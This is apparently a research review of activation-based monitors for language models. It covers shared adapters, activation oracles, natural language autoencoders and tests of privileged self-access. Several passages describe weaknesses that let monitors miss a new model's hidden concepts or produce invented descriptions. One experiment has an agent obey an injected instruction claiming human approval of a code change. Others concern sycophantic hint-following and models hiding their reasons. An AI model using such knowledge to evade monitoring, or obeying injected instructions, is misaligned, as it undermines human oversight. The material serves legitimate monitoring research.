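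A smaller set of experiments from 2026 found much weaker similarity between families. It covered six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia families. Across four pairs from different families, debiased CKA peaked at 0.18 to 0.22 and averaged 0.05 to 0.11 over all the layers compared. Between Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, it peaked at 0.91 and averaged 0.61. The weak similarity between families was unlikely to be due to chance, since none of 500 random shufflings of the texts produced a value as high.

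The next step was to fit linear maps on 10,000 general texts and use them to move probes. The table shows the accuracy of moved probes:

| Task | Llama-3.2-1B and 3B | Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Sports news or other news | 97% | 71% |
| Toxic or harmless text | 74% | 64% |

Probes moved between Gemma and Qwen did about as well as guessing at telling positive film reviews from negative ones. In a harder test, moved probes had to predict the next token. A probe moved between the two Llamas was right 58.9% of the time, compared with 63.4% for a probe trained on the receiving model. Between Gemma and Qwen, accuracy was 4.9%, but the ceiling was only 10.3% because the two models' tokens rarely matched.

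The author, who was new to the field and worked alone, cautions that the transfer tests cover only two pairs of models, one from different families and one from the same family. The author also notes that larger models may be more alike and that no probe was tested on a new kind of text. The maps may also have fitted badly. For news topics, a Gemma–Qwen map fitted on the task's own texts gave 50% accuracy, much worse than the one fitted on general texts.

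Small size alone can't explain these results, because three of Kim and colleagues' source models have between 1.7 and 3.2 billion parameters. The choice of Gemma may matter more, because a later Gemma model also failed the compatibility test. The low CKA values between families may also partly reflect uneven stretching, which a good adapter would undo.

### A concept only the new model has

When a model joins the shared space, its adapter learns to match the average of the source models. If the new model distinguishes covert deception from ordinary role-play but none of the source models does, their average contains nothing about the distinction. The new model's shared vector can be written as (s, βp), where s is what it has in common with the source models, p is the strength of the new concept (with a variance of 1), and β is how strongly the adapter writes that concept into the vector.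 The target is (s, 0), so the matching term adds β² to the error and pushes β towards zero.

The reconstruction term has the opposite effect, because the decoder can't restore p if the shared vector doesn't contain it. But a small β is enough, since the decoder can multiply the signal by 1/β. The concept may therefore survive as a faint signal. An existing monitor would still miss it, because it learned only from models in which no such signal was correlated with the label. Detecting the concept would require training a new monitor on labelled examples from the new model.

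Models with activations wider than 3,072 numbers face a harder limit. After whitening, all directions have roughly the same variance, so an adapter that keeps 3,072 of 4,096 directions should preserve about 75% of it. Kim and colleagues' measurements are close to this estimate:

| Activation length | Models | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,584 | Qwen2.5-7B | 86% | 83% |
| 4,096 | OLMo-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B | 75% | 73% |
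| 5,120 | Qwen3-14B | 60% | 59% |

For added models that fit within 3,072 numbers, the figure was 94% to 98%. When a model doesn't fit, the reconstruction term is about the same whichever whitened directions the adapter keeps, but the matching term rewards keeping those that predict the source models. The adapter is therefore likely to discard the distinctions specific to the new model first. Wider models are often more capable, so this design may lose the most information from the models an operator most needs to watch. A wider shared space would reduce this loss.

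A shared probe should work better on a concept that all the models have but whose value differs between them. Suppose "my answer is wrong" takes the values 1 and −1 equally often, and each source model's value matches the new model's on 80% of questions. The best linear prediction of the source models' average from the new model's value is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times that value. The signal shrinks but keeps its sign, so a shared probe could still read the new model's own state, even where the source models differ from it. However, an adapter can also predict the average from other cues, such as how hard the question is. Relying on those cues gives wrong readings when the new model fails on an easy question or succeeds on a hard one.

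Both conclusions follow from the training objective but remain untested. Researchers could test them by fine-tuning a model to have a hidden goal, adding that model to the shared space, and comparing a probe on its shared vectors with one on its original activations.

### Moving interventions

Learned maps can also move steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Adding v to A's activation changes B's corresponding activation from M·h_A to

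M·(h_A + v) = h_B + M·v

so the vector to add in B is Mv. A probe's weights change by M⁻ᵀ instead. If B stretches the first axis threefold, a steering vector of (1, 0) becomes (3, 0), while a probe of (1, 0) becomes (1/3, 0). The two rules agree only when M is a rotation or reflection. Treating a probe's weights as a steering vector, or the reverse, can therefore introduce errors even when the map is perfect.

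Kim and colleagues cite two 2025 papers that used maps between pairs of models for such transfers: *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, by Chen, Merullo and colleagues, and *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, by Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues. Together, the two groups transferred probes, dictionary features and safety interventions. Oozeer and colleagues also found some models hard to align with one another.

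A successful intervention is limited evidence that a shared monitor will work. The monitor needs model B's activations to move in the right direction without intervention when the concept is present, and not to do so when it is absent.

Kim and colleagues went further and replaced a whole activation. They translated one model's activation for the last token of a text, inserted it halfway through another model, and let the second model predict the next token. Across all pairs of different models, this prediction matched the second model's normal prediction in 72% to 88% of cases. The two models' normal predictions matched each other in only 59% to 67% of cases.

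When the text was a question about which AI model was speaking, Qwen still named itself Qwen after receiving Llama's activation. The translation may carry the text's content but drop what Llama would have said about itself. Alternatively, Qwen may have overridden the inserted information, since it kept its own activations for all the earlier tokens and its upper layers produced the answer.

### One describing model for many watched models

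*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) applies the adapter design to monitors that answer in words. One language model, the decoder, answers questions about activations from other models. The adapter turns a single activation into 64 soft tokens, vectors that take the place of word embeddings in the decoder's input. A linear layer first expands the activation into eight vectors. Then 64 learned queries gather information from these vectors through two layers of attention, which language models use to combine information from different tokens. This adapter has about 241 million parameters, roughly ten times as many as the largest pair in Kim and colleagues' main experiments.

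In the first training stage, the adapter learns to make the frozen decoder reproduce the text up to the point where the activation was taken. The texts are at most 64 tokens long. In the second stage, the adapter and a LoRA on the decoder train together on about 950,000 question-answer pairs covering facts, classification and the gist of a text. The decoder receives the question and the soft tokens, but not the text.

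Adapter-only transfer keeps the decoder and its LoRA frozen and trains a new adapter for another watched model. For activations from Qwen3-4B, a decoder whose LoRA came from training on Llama scored 0.347 on BERTScore, a measure of how similar an answer's meaning is to the reference answer's. Training the LoRA on Qwen3-4B itself gave 0.344. The next table shows the same measure for activations from Llama-3.1-8B:

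| Decoder | Classification | Facts | Gist | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.356 | 0.421 | 0.317 | 0.379 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.353 | 0.402 | 0.319 | 0.369 |
| Qwen3-4B, adapter-only transfer | 0.321 | 0.381 | 0.308 | 0.346 |

The first two rows compare self-decoding, where a model describes its own activations, with cross-decoding, where another model does. Llama's overall advantage of 0.010 is at the edge of statistical significance and comes mostly from questions about facts. Llama is also twice the size of the Qwen decoder. With Qwen3-14B as the decoder, cross-decoding scored 0.388, higher than Llama's score on its own activations. Self-decoding and cross-decoding did not differ significantly for Gemma-3-4B, which is about the same size as Qwen3-4B. The decoder's ability therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether it matches the watched model.

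Cross-decoding can also use less compute. Training a 4-billion-parameter decoder on stored activations from Gemma-3-12B took 14.3 GPU-hours per pass through the data, compared with 33.6 for self-decoding with the 12-billion-parameter model. The smaller decoder's validation loss was slightly worse, at 1.66 compared with 1.60.

None of the tasks involves a concept on which the watched models differ. Qwen3-14B wrote all the reference answers from the texts, so the right answer is the same whichever model supplies the activation. A decoder can therefore answer every question by recovering the text from the activation, which is what the first training stage teaches. The comparison is good evidence that a foreign decoder can recover text about as well as the watched model's own decoder, but it provides no evidence about whether a foreign decoder can report that the watched model is lying or holds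 a false belief.

Even on these tasks, the answers were often wrong in detail. Two language-model judges rated a sample of 50 self-decoded answers per task from Qwen3-4B. For facts, they rated the topic at least partly right in 64% to 70% of answers, but the details in only 24% to 30%. For gists, they rated the topic at least partly right in 8% to 16% of answers and the details in 4% to 6%. One answer described Lebanese forces moving into a refugee camp when the text was about Syria redeploying its forces in Lebanon. A monitor that confuses who did what could attribute to the model something the user proposed.

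### Learning from each model's own mistakes

In *Beyond Token Probes*, Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025) trained adapters on labels that differ between models. Their monitor, ACT-ViT, predicts whether the watched model's answer to a question is correct.

The design also handles differences in where models store a signal. Among probes trained on individual layers and tokens, the best ones for questions about film roles were near the middle of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B but in the last layers of Qwen2.5-7B. The signal was strongest near the end of the answer in Llama and Qwen, and near the beginning in Mistral. Probing Llama and Qwen at Mistral's best position lowered AUROC by about 7 points (on a scale of 100). An adapter attached to one fixed layer and token could therefore fail even if it translated the coordinates perfectly.

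ACT-ViT takes the activations from all layers and all tokens of the answer and arranges them in a grid, like the pixels of an image. It keeps the largest values in each region, which shrinks the grid to 8 layers by 100 tokens. A linear adapter for each model then converts the vector in each cell to a common length, and a shared network modelled on image classifiers processes the grid.

To test transfer, the researchers trained the system on two models and froze the shared network. For the third model, they trained only a new adapter, separately for each of five datasets. It beat the best single-position probe in 13 of 15 combinations of model and dataset. A more informative comparison is with the same design trained entirely on the watched model. The table gives the average AUROC over the five datasets:

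| Watched model | Best single-position probe | Whole monitor trained on this model | Frozen shared network, new adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.804 | 0.818 | 0.825 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.815 | 0.825 | 0.822 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.859 | 0.890 | 0.894 |

Training only the adapter worked about as well as training the whole monitor, so most of the monitor's parameters did not have to be trained on the watched model. But unlike the adapters in Kim and colleagues' shared space, this adapter was trained on the watched model's labelled answers, so it could learn directly which activations accompany that model's mistakes. Testing a new adapter with a frozen network with random weights would show how much of the result depends on what the network had learned from other models.

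Once a model has an adapter, researchers can use fewer labelled answers to extend the monitor to a new dataset. For Mistral on HotpotQA, the researchers started with a system trained on the other 14 model-dataset combinations, which included Mistral on other datasets. After they adjusted its adapter with about 1,000 labelled answers, the system beat a probe trained on 10,000. Without any labels from the new dataset, systems trained on the other 14 combinations beat the best score based on the model's output probabilities in 13 of 15 cases.

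Training a monitor to read whole grids takes a lot of storage. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) reports that ACT-ViT needed 106 to 122 gigabytes for 99,600 answers to TriviaQA questions, about four times as much as a newer method that compresses the activations. ACT-ViT was still more accurate on that dataset, by 1.1 points for one of the two models tested and 3.1 points for the other.

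ACT-ViT's results are the best evidence that a shared monitor can handle labels that vary by model, but they don't show that it reads a private state of the model. The activations come from the answer itself, and whether an answer to a trivia question is correct doesn't depend on which model wrote it. The monitor could therefore succeed by recognising false statements, as another language model reading the transcript might. To tell whether it reads a private state or only recognises false statements, researchers would need to run the same written answers through several models and test whether each model's activations predict what that model itself would have answered.

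## Monitors built from a copy of the model they watch

A monitor that starts as a copy of the watched model doesn't have to learn to translate that model's activations, as an adapter does, because its own activations have the same length and coordinates. The copy has also learned the same concepts, including any that other models lack, and it can describe them in words because it is a language model. For these reasons, monitors that answer questions about activations usually start as copies of the model they watch.

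A copy of the watched model also needs training before it can work as a monitor. These monitors usually take an activation from the middle of the watched model and insert it near the bottom of the copy, where the layers normally receive something much closer to a word embedding. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) found that an unmodified copy responds to such an activation with nonsense.

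### How an activation oracle works

To use an activation oracle, researchers run the watched model on a text and record its activations at one layer. *Activation Oracles* uses a layer 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through the network during training and the halfway layer in its tests. The oracle can receive a single activation or a sequence of them.

The oracle's prompt contains the number of the layer, one placeholder token for each activation, and a question, such as whether the text is positive. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add each activation v to the placeholder's own activation h, having first rescaled v to the length of h:

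h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. An inserted activation v of (0, 20) shrinks to (0, 5), and the sum is (3, 9). Rescaling lets one oracle handle vectors from different sources without separate tuning, but it discards any information carried only by their length. The researchers add v to h because replacing h with v made activations grow too large during training. The remaining layers then process the prompt as usual, and the oracle writes its answer.

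A LoRA learns this task from about a million examples. Some are questions about a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model), such as what tone it requires. Others are yes-or-no questions made from seven existing classification datasets. In the rest, the oracle gets the activations for 1 to 20 consecutive tokens and must predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after them. These examples need no labels, so they can be made from any text. Oracles trained on all three kinds of example did best in ten of twelve combinations of model and test.

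This training leaves oracles prone to text inversion. The tests were harder than the training because they included models fine-tuned to keep a secret that wasn't in the prompt.

### Natural language autoencoders

Someone who uses an oracle has to know what to ask. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues designed the natural language autoencoder to describe an activation without needing a question. Its two parts both start as copies of the watched model.

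The verbalizer is a full copy. It receives a fixed prompt in which the activation, multiplied by a constant, takes the place of one token's embedding, and it writes a short description. The reconstructor is a copy cut off after the layer that the activation came from. It receives only the description, and a learned linear map with a constant added turns its final activation into an estimate, ĥ, of the original activation, h. Training minimises the squared distance between the two. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

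FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

Before this training can work, the two copies need preliminary training on summaries of many text fragments, written by Claude Opus 4.5. The verbalizer learns to produce each summary from the activation for the fragment's last token, and the reconstructor learns to produce that activation from the summary. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

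The verbalizer then trains with reinforcement learning. It writes descriptions of an activation and receives a higher reward for those that lead to a closer reconstruction, while the reconstructor keeps learning from the new descriptions. A penalty helps keep the verbalizer's text readable. The finished autoencoders have an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in other languages, such as Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the responses had not.

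In another test, Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, and the model went on to end the next line with "rabbit". Anyone who read the first line could guess this word, so the description is weak evidence of what the model was planning. The researchers therefore changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. The model then stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house", although the intervention worked only about half the time.

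### An autoencoder that started from false statements

The descriptions often contain invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is more reliable than the specifics, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring tokens.

The training objective doesn't reward true statements. If the verbalizer wrote "cats" for every text about dogs and "dogs" for every text about cats, the reconstructor could learn the swap and recover the activations just as well.

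A later experiment used the published code to train two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from Claude's normal summaries and the other from descriptions that Claude had made false on purpose. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged how many of the claims in each autoencoder's descriptions of 1,000 new texts were plausible.

| Starting descriptions | FVE before reinforcement learning | FVE after | Plausible claims before | Plausible claims after |
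|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder eventually reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although over 99% of its claims were implausible. Reinforcement learning also made the normal autoencoder's descriptions less accurate.

A few true words may carry most of the information. Even when Claude invented everything else, it almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder that started with only the final paragraph of each normal description, which describes the end of the text, still reached an FVE of 0.67. False claims could also follow a regular pattern that the reconstructor learns to decode, as in the cats and dogs example.

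Training did remove content that carried no information. When every starting description ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, that sentence disappeared within the first 100 of about 780 training steps.

The experiment covered one small model and used a fifth as many documents as the published setup. It also compared claims with the text, so a claim that is false about the text could in principle be true of the activation. Larger models may do better. For Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were plausible, but only 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. That autoencoder had an FVE of 0.61, lower than either Qwen autoencoder, so a high FVE doesn't show that the descriptions are true. Starting from a copy doesn't guarantee true descriptions either, since both parts of each Qwen autoencoder started as copies of Qwen.

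### Testing for privileged access

Testing whether a copy makes a better monitor than another model requires training both on the same task. Li, Guo and colleagues did this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026, first released in November 2025). (They are a different group from the one that tested LIT on invented biographies.) Their privileged access hypothesis is that a model can learn to explain its own internals more accurately than another model can learn to explain them. They tested it on three tasks, using standard interpretability methods to obtain the correct answers.

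- **Feature description.** The explaining model receives a direction from the watched model's activation space in place of a word embedding and has to describe what kind of text activates it.
- **Activation patching.** The researchers run the watched model on a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" and replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explaining model receives the text and the replacement activation, and has to predict whether the output will change and what it will be.
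- **Hint removal.** The watched model answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint, such as "The answer is B". The explaining model has to predict the answer without the hint. It receives only text.

For feature description, the main watched model was Llama-3.1-8B. The explaining models trained only on sparse autoencoder features but were also tested on whole activations and on differences between pairs of activations. The explaining models Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B received their input through a linear map for each layer, which normally started from random values and trained with the rest of the model. For the 70B model, the researchers also tried fitting the map beforehand to match the two models' activations on the same text.

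In the table, the scores for new features are a language-model judge's ratings of how well each description matched a reference. The other scores are correlations, multiplied by 100, between a direction's actual activation on each token and the activation another model predicted from the description.

| Explaining model | New features | Whole activations | Activation differences |
|---|---|---|---|
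| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights trained | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 76.0 | 50.6 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, LoRA, random map | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, LoRA, fitted map | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 40.1 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

Llama-3.1-8B beat Qwen3-8B by about 6 points on new features and almost 29 points on whole activations. Even an untrained copy of Llama-3.1-8B did much better than the trained Qwen model on whole activations, although the untrained copy's score is the best of five attempts with the activation at different strengths.

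The copy, Llama-3.1-8B, also needed less training data than Qwen3-8B, which matters to developers because reference descriptions are expensive to produce. With 1,024 training features per layer, or 0.8% of the total, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, while Qwen reached 24% to 66%. Llama then scored about 44 on whole activations, compared with 38.9 for a baseline that used all the data and reused the description of the most similar training feature.

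A second experiment, with Gemma-2-9B as the watched model, gave a more mixed result. Gemma-2-9B scored 43.5 on its own features and Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.5, but the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B scored 57.1. Better instruction following can evidently make up for slightly different activations.

For the other two tasks, the next table shows how often each explaining model's prediction was exactly right:

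| Task | Watched model | Explained by itself | Explained by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Activation patching | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 41.7% |
| Hint removal | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| Hint removal | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8% | 56.7% |

Both models were better at explaining themselves, so a general difference in ability between them can't account for the results.

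### Self-knowledge or a shared space?

According to *Can LLMs Introspect?*, such advantages arise because a model needs no alignment to read its own activations. On this view, they are not evidence of introspection.

The paper sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. A model's report must depend on its internal states in a way that the input alone doesn't reveal, and it must come from a representation of those states. A model that classifies a review as positive uses its internal representation of sentiment, but people wouldn't call this introspection. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeded a certain length could be accurate without representing anything about the model's own processing.

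The paper also re-examines other claims that models can introspect without special training. In one earlier study, models predicted labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Classifiers given only the input's token vectors, before any layer had processed them, did at least as well. In another study, models detected when researchers had added a vector to their activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B could do this too, but they also reported tampering when the prompt told them that they were obsessed with some concept, so they may have detected only that something was unusual.

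An operator needs a monitor to be accurate, whether or not it introspects. Alignment matters more in practice because it affects how well a monitor built from a different model could do with a good adapter. If the copy's advantage comes only from sharing the watched model's space, it should shrink as the adapter improves and disappear once the adapter preserves everything relevant. In that case, a close relative of the watched model, which has nearly the same coordinates, should do about as well as the copy. If models have special knowledge of themselves, the copy should keep its advantage over close relatives and over monitors with a perfect adapter.

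The results for feature description mostly support the shared-space reading. Llama-3-8B, a close relative of Llama-3.1-8B, explained that model's features as well as Llama-3.1-8B did. When the 70B model and the copy were both trained with LoRA, fitting the map beforehand closed 84% of the gap between them on new features, 56% on whole activations and 39% on activation differences. The earlier cross-decoding results also fit this reading, since foreign decoders with trained adapters answered questions about a text nearly as well as the model's own decoder.

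The remaining gaps could come from an imperfect map. As written, the fitting procedure pairs layers with the same number, although the 8B model has 32 layers and the 70B model has 80, so the small model's last layers would be paired with layers less than halfway through the large one. Li and colleagues didn't report results for Qwen3-8B with a map fitted beforehand, which would have been a more direct test with a model from another family.

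They also found that explaining models tended to do better when their activations were more similar to those of the watched model. Similarity to Llama-3.1-8B, measured by dot products, was 97% for Llama-3-8B, 85% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 21% for the 70B model with its fitted map, and 0.1% for Qwen3-8B. But this measure compares coordinates directly, so the correlation isn't evidence that Qwen lacks concepts Llama has.

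Differences in coordinates can't explain the results for hint removal, because that task involves no inserted activations. The copy probably has an advantage because it can answer the question without the hint, and its answer will often match the watched model's, since the two started with the same weights. *Can LLMs Introspect?* calls a similar process self-simulation and counts it as privileged access, but not as introspection in the strong sense.

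Self-simulation may also explain much of the advantage in activation patching. Without the replacement activation, Qwen3-8B predicted its own outputs correctly 59.9% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B predicted Qwen's outputs correctly only 54.1% of the time with it. Llama scored 45.2% on its own outputs without the activation, compared with Qwen's 41.7% on them with it. A better adapter for the activation would therefore probably leave much of the gap. However, an operator can learn how a model would answer without a hint by removing the hint and running the model again, so this advantage is a weak reason to train a copy as a monitor.

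### Explanations of a model's own decisions

Models may also reveal something about themselves in their ordinary explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. A second model then predicted what the first would decide about a similar patient, who differed in at most two characteristics. It made one prediction without the explanation and another with it. The measure of an explanation's value is

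gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of errors that an explanation removes, so raising accuracy from 70% to 80% is a gain of 33%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%.

To test for self-knowledge, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had made the same decision. This lowered the gain in all five model families, by 1.7 percentage points (Gemma 3) to 4.3 (GPT-5). The replacements still provided 88% to 95% of the original gain. Part of the difference may come from reasoning models' ability to draw on their written reasoning when they explain a decision. The Gemma 3 models don't reason this way, but the advantage of their own explanations was still statistically significant.

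This evidence comes from what models write, not from a monitor reading their activations. The comparison also favoured the watched model, because the other models were explaining their own decisions, which they may have reached for different reasons, and had not been trained to explain the watched model's. The study suggests that a model's explanations contain some information specific to how that model decides, but it doesn't show that a different model trained as a monitor would miss this information.

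Self-explanations can also mislead. In about 5% to 15% of the new cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men and explained that, with equal numbers at risk, it would not actively intervene. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men with the four women in the other lane, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. The models in these tests had no clear incentive to hide their reasons, so the results may not apply to a model that is trying to deceive.

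### Vague and invented answers

Activation oracles often give answers that are too general to check or contain invented details. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to improve an oracle for Qwen3-8B by changing its training. They argue that the usual questions about system prompts encourage vagueness and guessing, because the answers are often hard to recover from the activations.

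In their replacement dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits a piece of the watched model's reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the watched model's activations on that text. For the task of predicting nearby tokens, the researchers replaced web text with the watched model's reasoning. They also gave the oracle activations from five neighbouring layers and inserted them at twice the previous strength.

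These changes raised the oracle's score on AObench, a new set of tests, from 0.244 to 0.435 after adjustment for chance. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310 but made invented details more common, which Bauer and colleagues attribute to the oracle making more specific claims. The other changes reversed this, and the score for avoiding such errors rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, which is still low. The researchers describe the improvement in the oracle's abilities as marginal but consider the oracle much easier to use.

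Some remedies need no retraining. One is to ask the same question several times and keep only answers that recur. In a test where the oracle had to find a secret word, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Requiring at least eight of ten answers to agree raised this to 94.3%, but left the oracle without an answer in about four-fifths of cases. Supplying activations for more tokens also reduces errors. When the oracle had to explain why Qwen3-8B was about to reconsider its reasoning, its average score rose from 1.26 out of 5 with one activation to 2.10 with the last 50. An ordinary copy of Qwen3-8B that read the full text scored lower than 2.10.

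An oracle can detect something that its yes-or-no answers don't show. The original oracle tended to answer "no" whatever the question, so its accuracy on a test for sycophancy was only 50%. But the difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" had an AUROC of 0.83, so an operator could have made a useful monitor by setting a threshold on that difference.

Oracles trained on specific tasks consistently matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. An operator who already knows which concept to look for and has labelled examples would therefore do better with a probe, which takes far less compute to run. Bauer and colleagues recommend oracles mainly for complex, open-ended questions.

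They also tried a copy of Qwen3-8B that received no activations, only the text that the watched model had processed. After training on the same tasks, it performed about as well as the oracle. Since it had the same starting weights, it may have been able to compute much the same activations itself. The researchers ran this comparison only once, early in the project, and don't consider it strong evidence. They point out that if such a copy matched the oracle on every task, oracles would have no advantage for monitoring but could still show what information a particular activation contains.

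## How much a model's own activations add to its text

A language model's activations follow from its weights and the text it has processed, so a copy of the model could recompute them from the exact transcript. This makes it hard to tell what a monitor gains from the activations of the original run. One test is to alter the transcript slightly, run the model on the altered version, and train a second monitor on those activations. If the second monitor predicts the model's original behaviour as well as the first does, the first doesn't benefit from anything specific to the original run.

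### Did the hint change the answer?

*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* applies this test to two tasks. The first uses Scruples, a collection of posts in which people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The watched model answers A for yes or B for no, without written reasoning. It sees each post once in neutral form and again with a hint, in which the user gives an opinion. The researchers keep only the cases where the model gives the hinted answer. The label is then

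y = 1 if the model gave the other answer without the hint, and 0 if it gave the same answer

Every transcript therefore contains a hint and an answer that agrees with it. To predict the label, the monitor has to infer how the model would have answered without the hint.

In the second task, the model acts as an agent that retrieves a proposed code change and accepts or rejects it. The retrieved data includes an injected instruction that claims a human has already approved the change and tells the model to accept it. For each change the model accepted, the monitor predicts whether the model would have rejected it without the instruction.

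### A monitor that switches on after the transcript

The monitor is a LoRA attached to the watched model. An ordinary LoRA would alter how the model processes the transcript, so the researchers keep this one off until the transcript ends. Each adapted layer turns its input h into

h′ = (W + m·(α/R)·BA)·h

where R is the rank, α is a scaling constant, and m is 0 during the transcript and 1 afterwards. A special token switches the LoRA on. The model then reads a question, such as whether the answer would have changed without the hint, and answers yes or no.

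While answering, the model uses information it stored for every earlier token at every layer, computed with the LoRA off. Unlike many probes, the monitor therefore doesn't depend on someone choosing the right layer or token. The main experiments use a rank-1 LoRA, the smallest possible. Higher ranks, up to 8, slightly improved all the monitors but changed the differences between them little.

The researchers first checked that such a monitor can report something that isn't in the text. They took a random vector and either added it to or subtracted it from Qwen3-14B's activation for the answer token, two-thirds of the way through the network. The trained monitor could distinguish the two cases, even though the transcript held no clue about which was which. So if activations from the original run added little on the real tasks, the reason would not be that the monitor could only read the words.

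### Three altered contexts

The researchers altered each transcript in three ways and trained a separate monitor on each version, always with labels from the original run. For the paraphrased version, GPT-5.4 nano reworded the post. The serialised version kept the text but put it all in a single user message, with tags showing who wrote each part. The third kept the text and the chat format but added a system prompt describing the conversation as a replay.

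The "original" monitors also train on a replay, one that reproduces the exact tokens. Training on activations from the live run instead gave nearly identical results, so an operator who saves the exact tokens could run this kind of monitor later without storing activations.

The table shows AUROCs on the Scruples task, averaged over five training runs. The last row comes from unrounded scores.

| Monitor | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
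|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watched model asked directly, no training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Answer probabilities | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Paraphrased | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Serialised | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Added system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Gain over best altered context | +0.010 | +0.014 | +0.004 | +0.009 |

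The original run scored highest for every model, but it beat the best altered context by at most 0.014. The scores were already close to 1.0, so this gain matters somewhat more than its size suggests. For Qwen3-32B, it closes about a third of the remaining gap to a perfect score, and F1 rises from 0.82 to 0.86.

The researchers compared the original monitors with the three altered contexts and the answer-probability baseline, for a total of 24 comparisons across both tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the gain was entirely above zero in 21 of them. The other three all involve Gemma-4-12B, including its comparisons with the serialised and system-prompt versions on Scruples. The intervals may be somewhat too narrow because they treat the five runs as independent, although all five reshuffle the same data.

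Paraphrasing caused a much larger loss, between 0.067 and 0.102. But this loss doesn't measure how much the original activations add, because the text changed too. For 13% to 17% of the test examples, the paraphrase has a different label from the original. Even a monitor that perfectly predicted the model's behavior on the paraphrase would be wrong about the original that often.

The agent task gave similar results. With Qwen3-14B, the original monitor scored 0.94 and the others 0.88 to 0.93. With Gemma-4-12B, the original monitor scored 0.80 and the others 0.74 to 0.79. The comparison excludes the two larger models because they accepted or rejected nearly every code change.

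### A baseline from answer probabilities

The answer-probability baseline needs no training. It scores each example by

log p(other answer) − log p(hinted answer)

using the probabilities the model gave the two answers when it saw the hint. If the hinted answer had a probability of 0.55, the score is −0.2; if it had 0.99, the score is −4.6. The higher score suggests a model that only just followed the hint and might have answered differently without it.

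On Scruples, this simple calculation did about as well as the best altered context for Qwen3-32B, and the original monitor scored only 0.013 higher. The calculation was much less reliable on the agent task, scoring 0.56 for Qwen3-14B, barely above chance, but 0.82 for Gemma-4-12B, slightly above the trained monitor's 0.80. That last difference was not statistically significant, and Gemma's monitor had less than half as much training data as Qwen's. The calculation also requires the model to choose between two one-token answers, so it has no obvious equivalent for an agent's behaviour over a long task.

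### When a paraphrase changes the label

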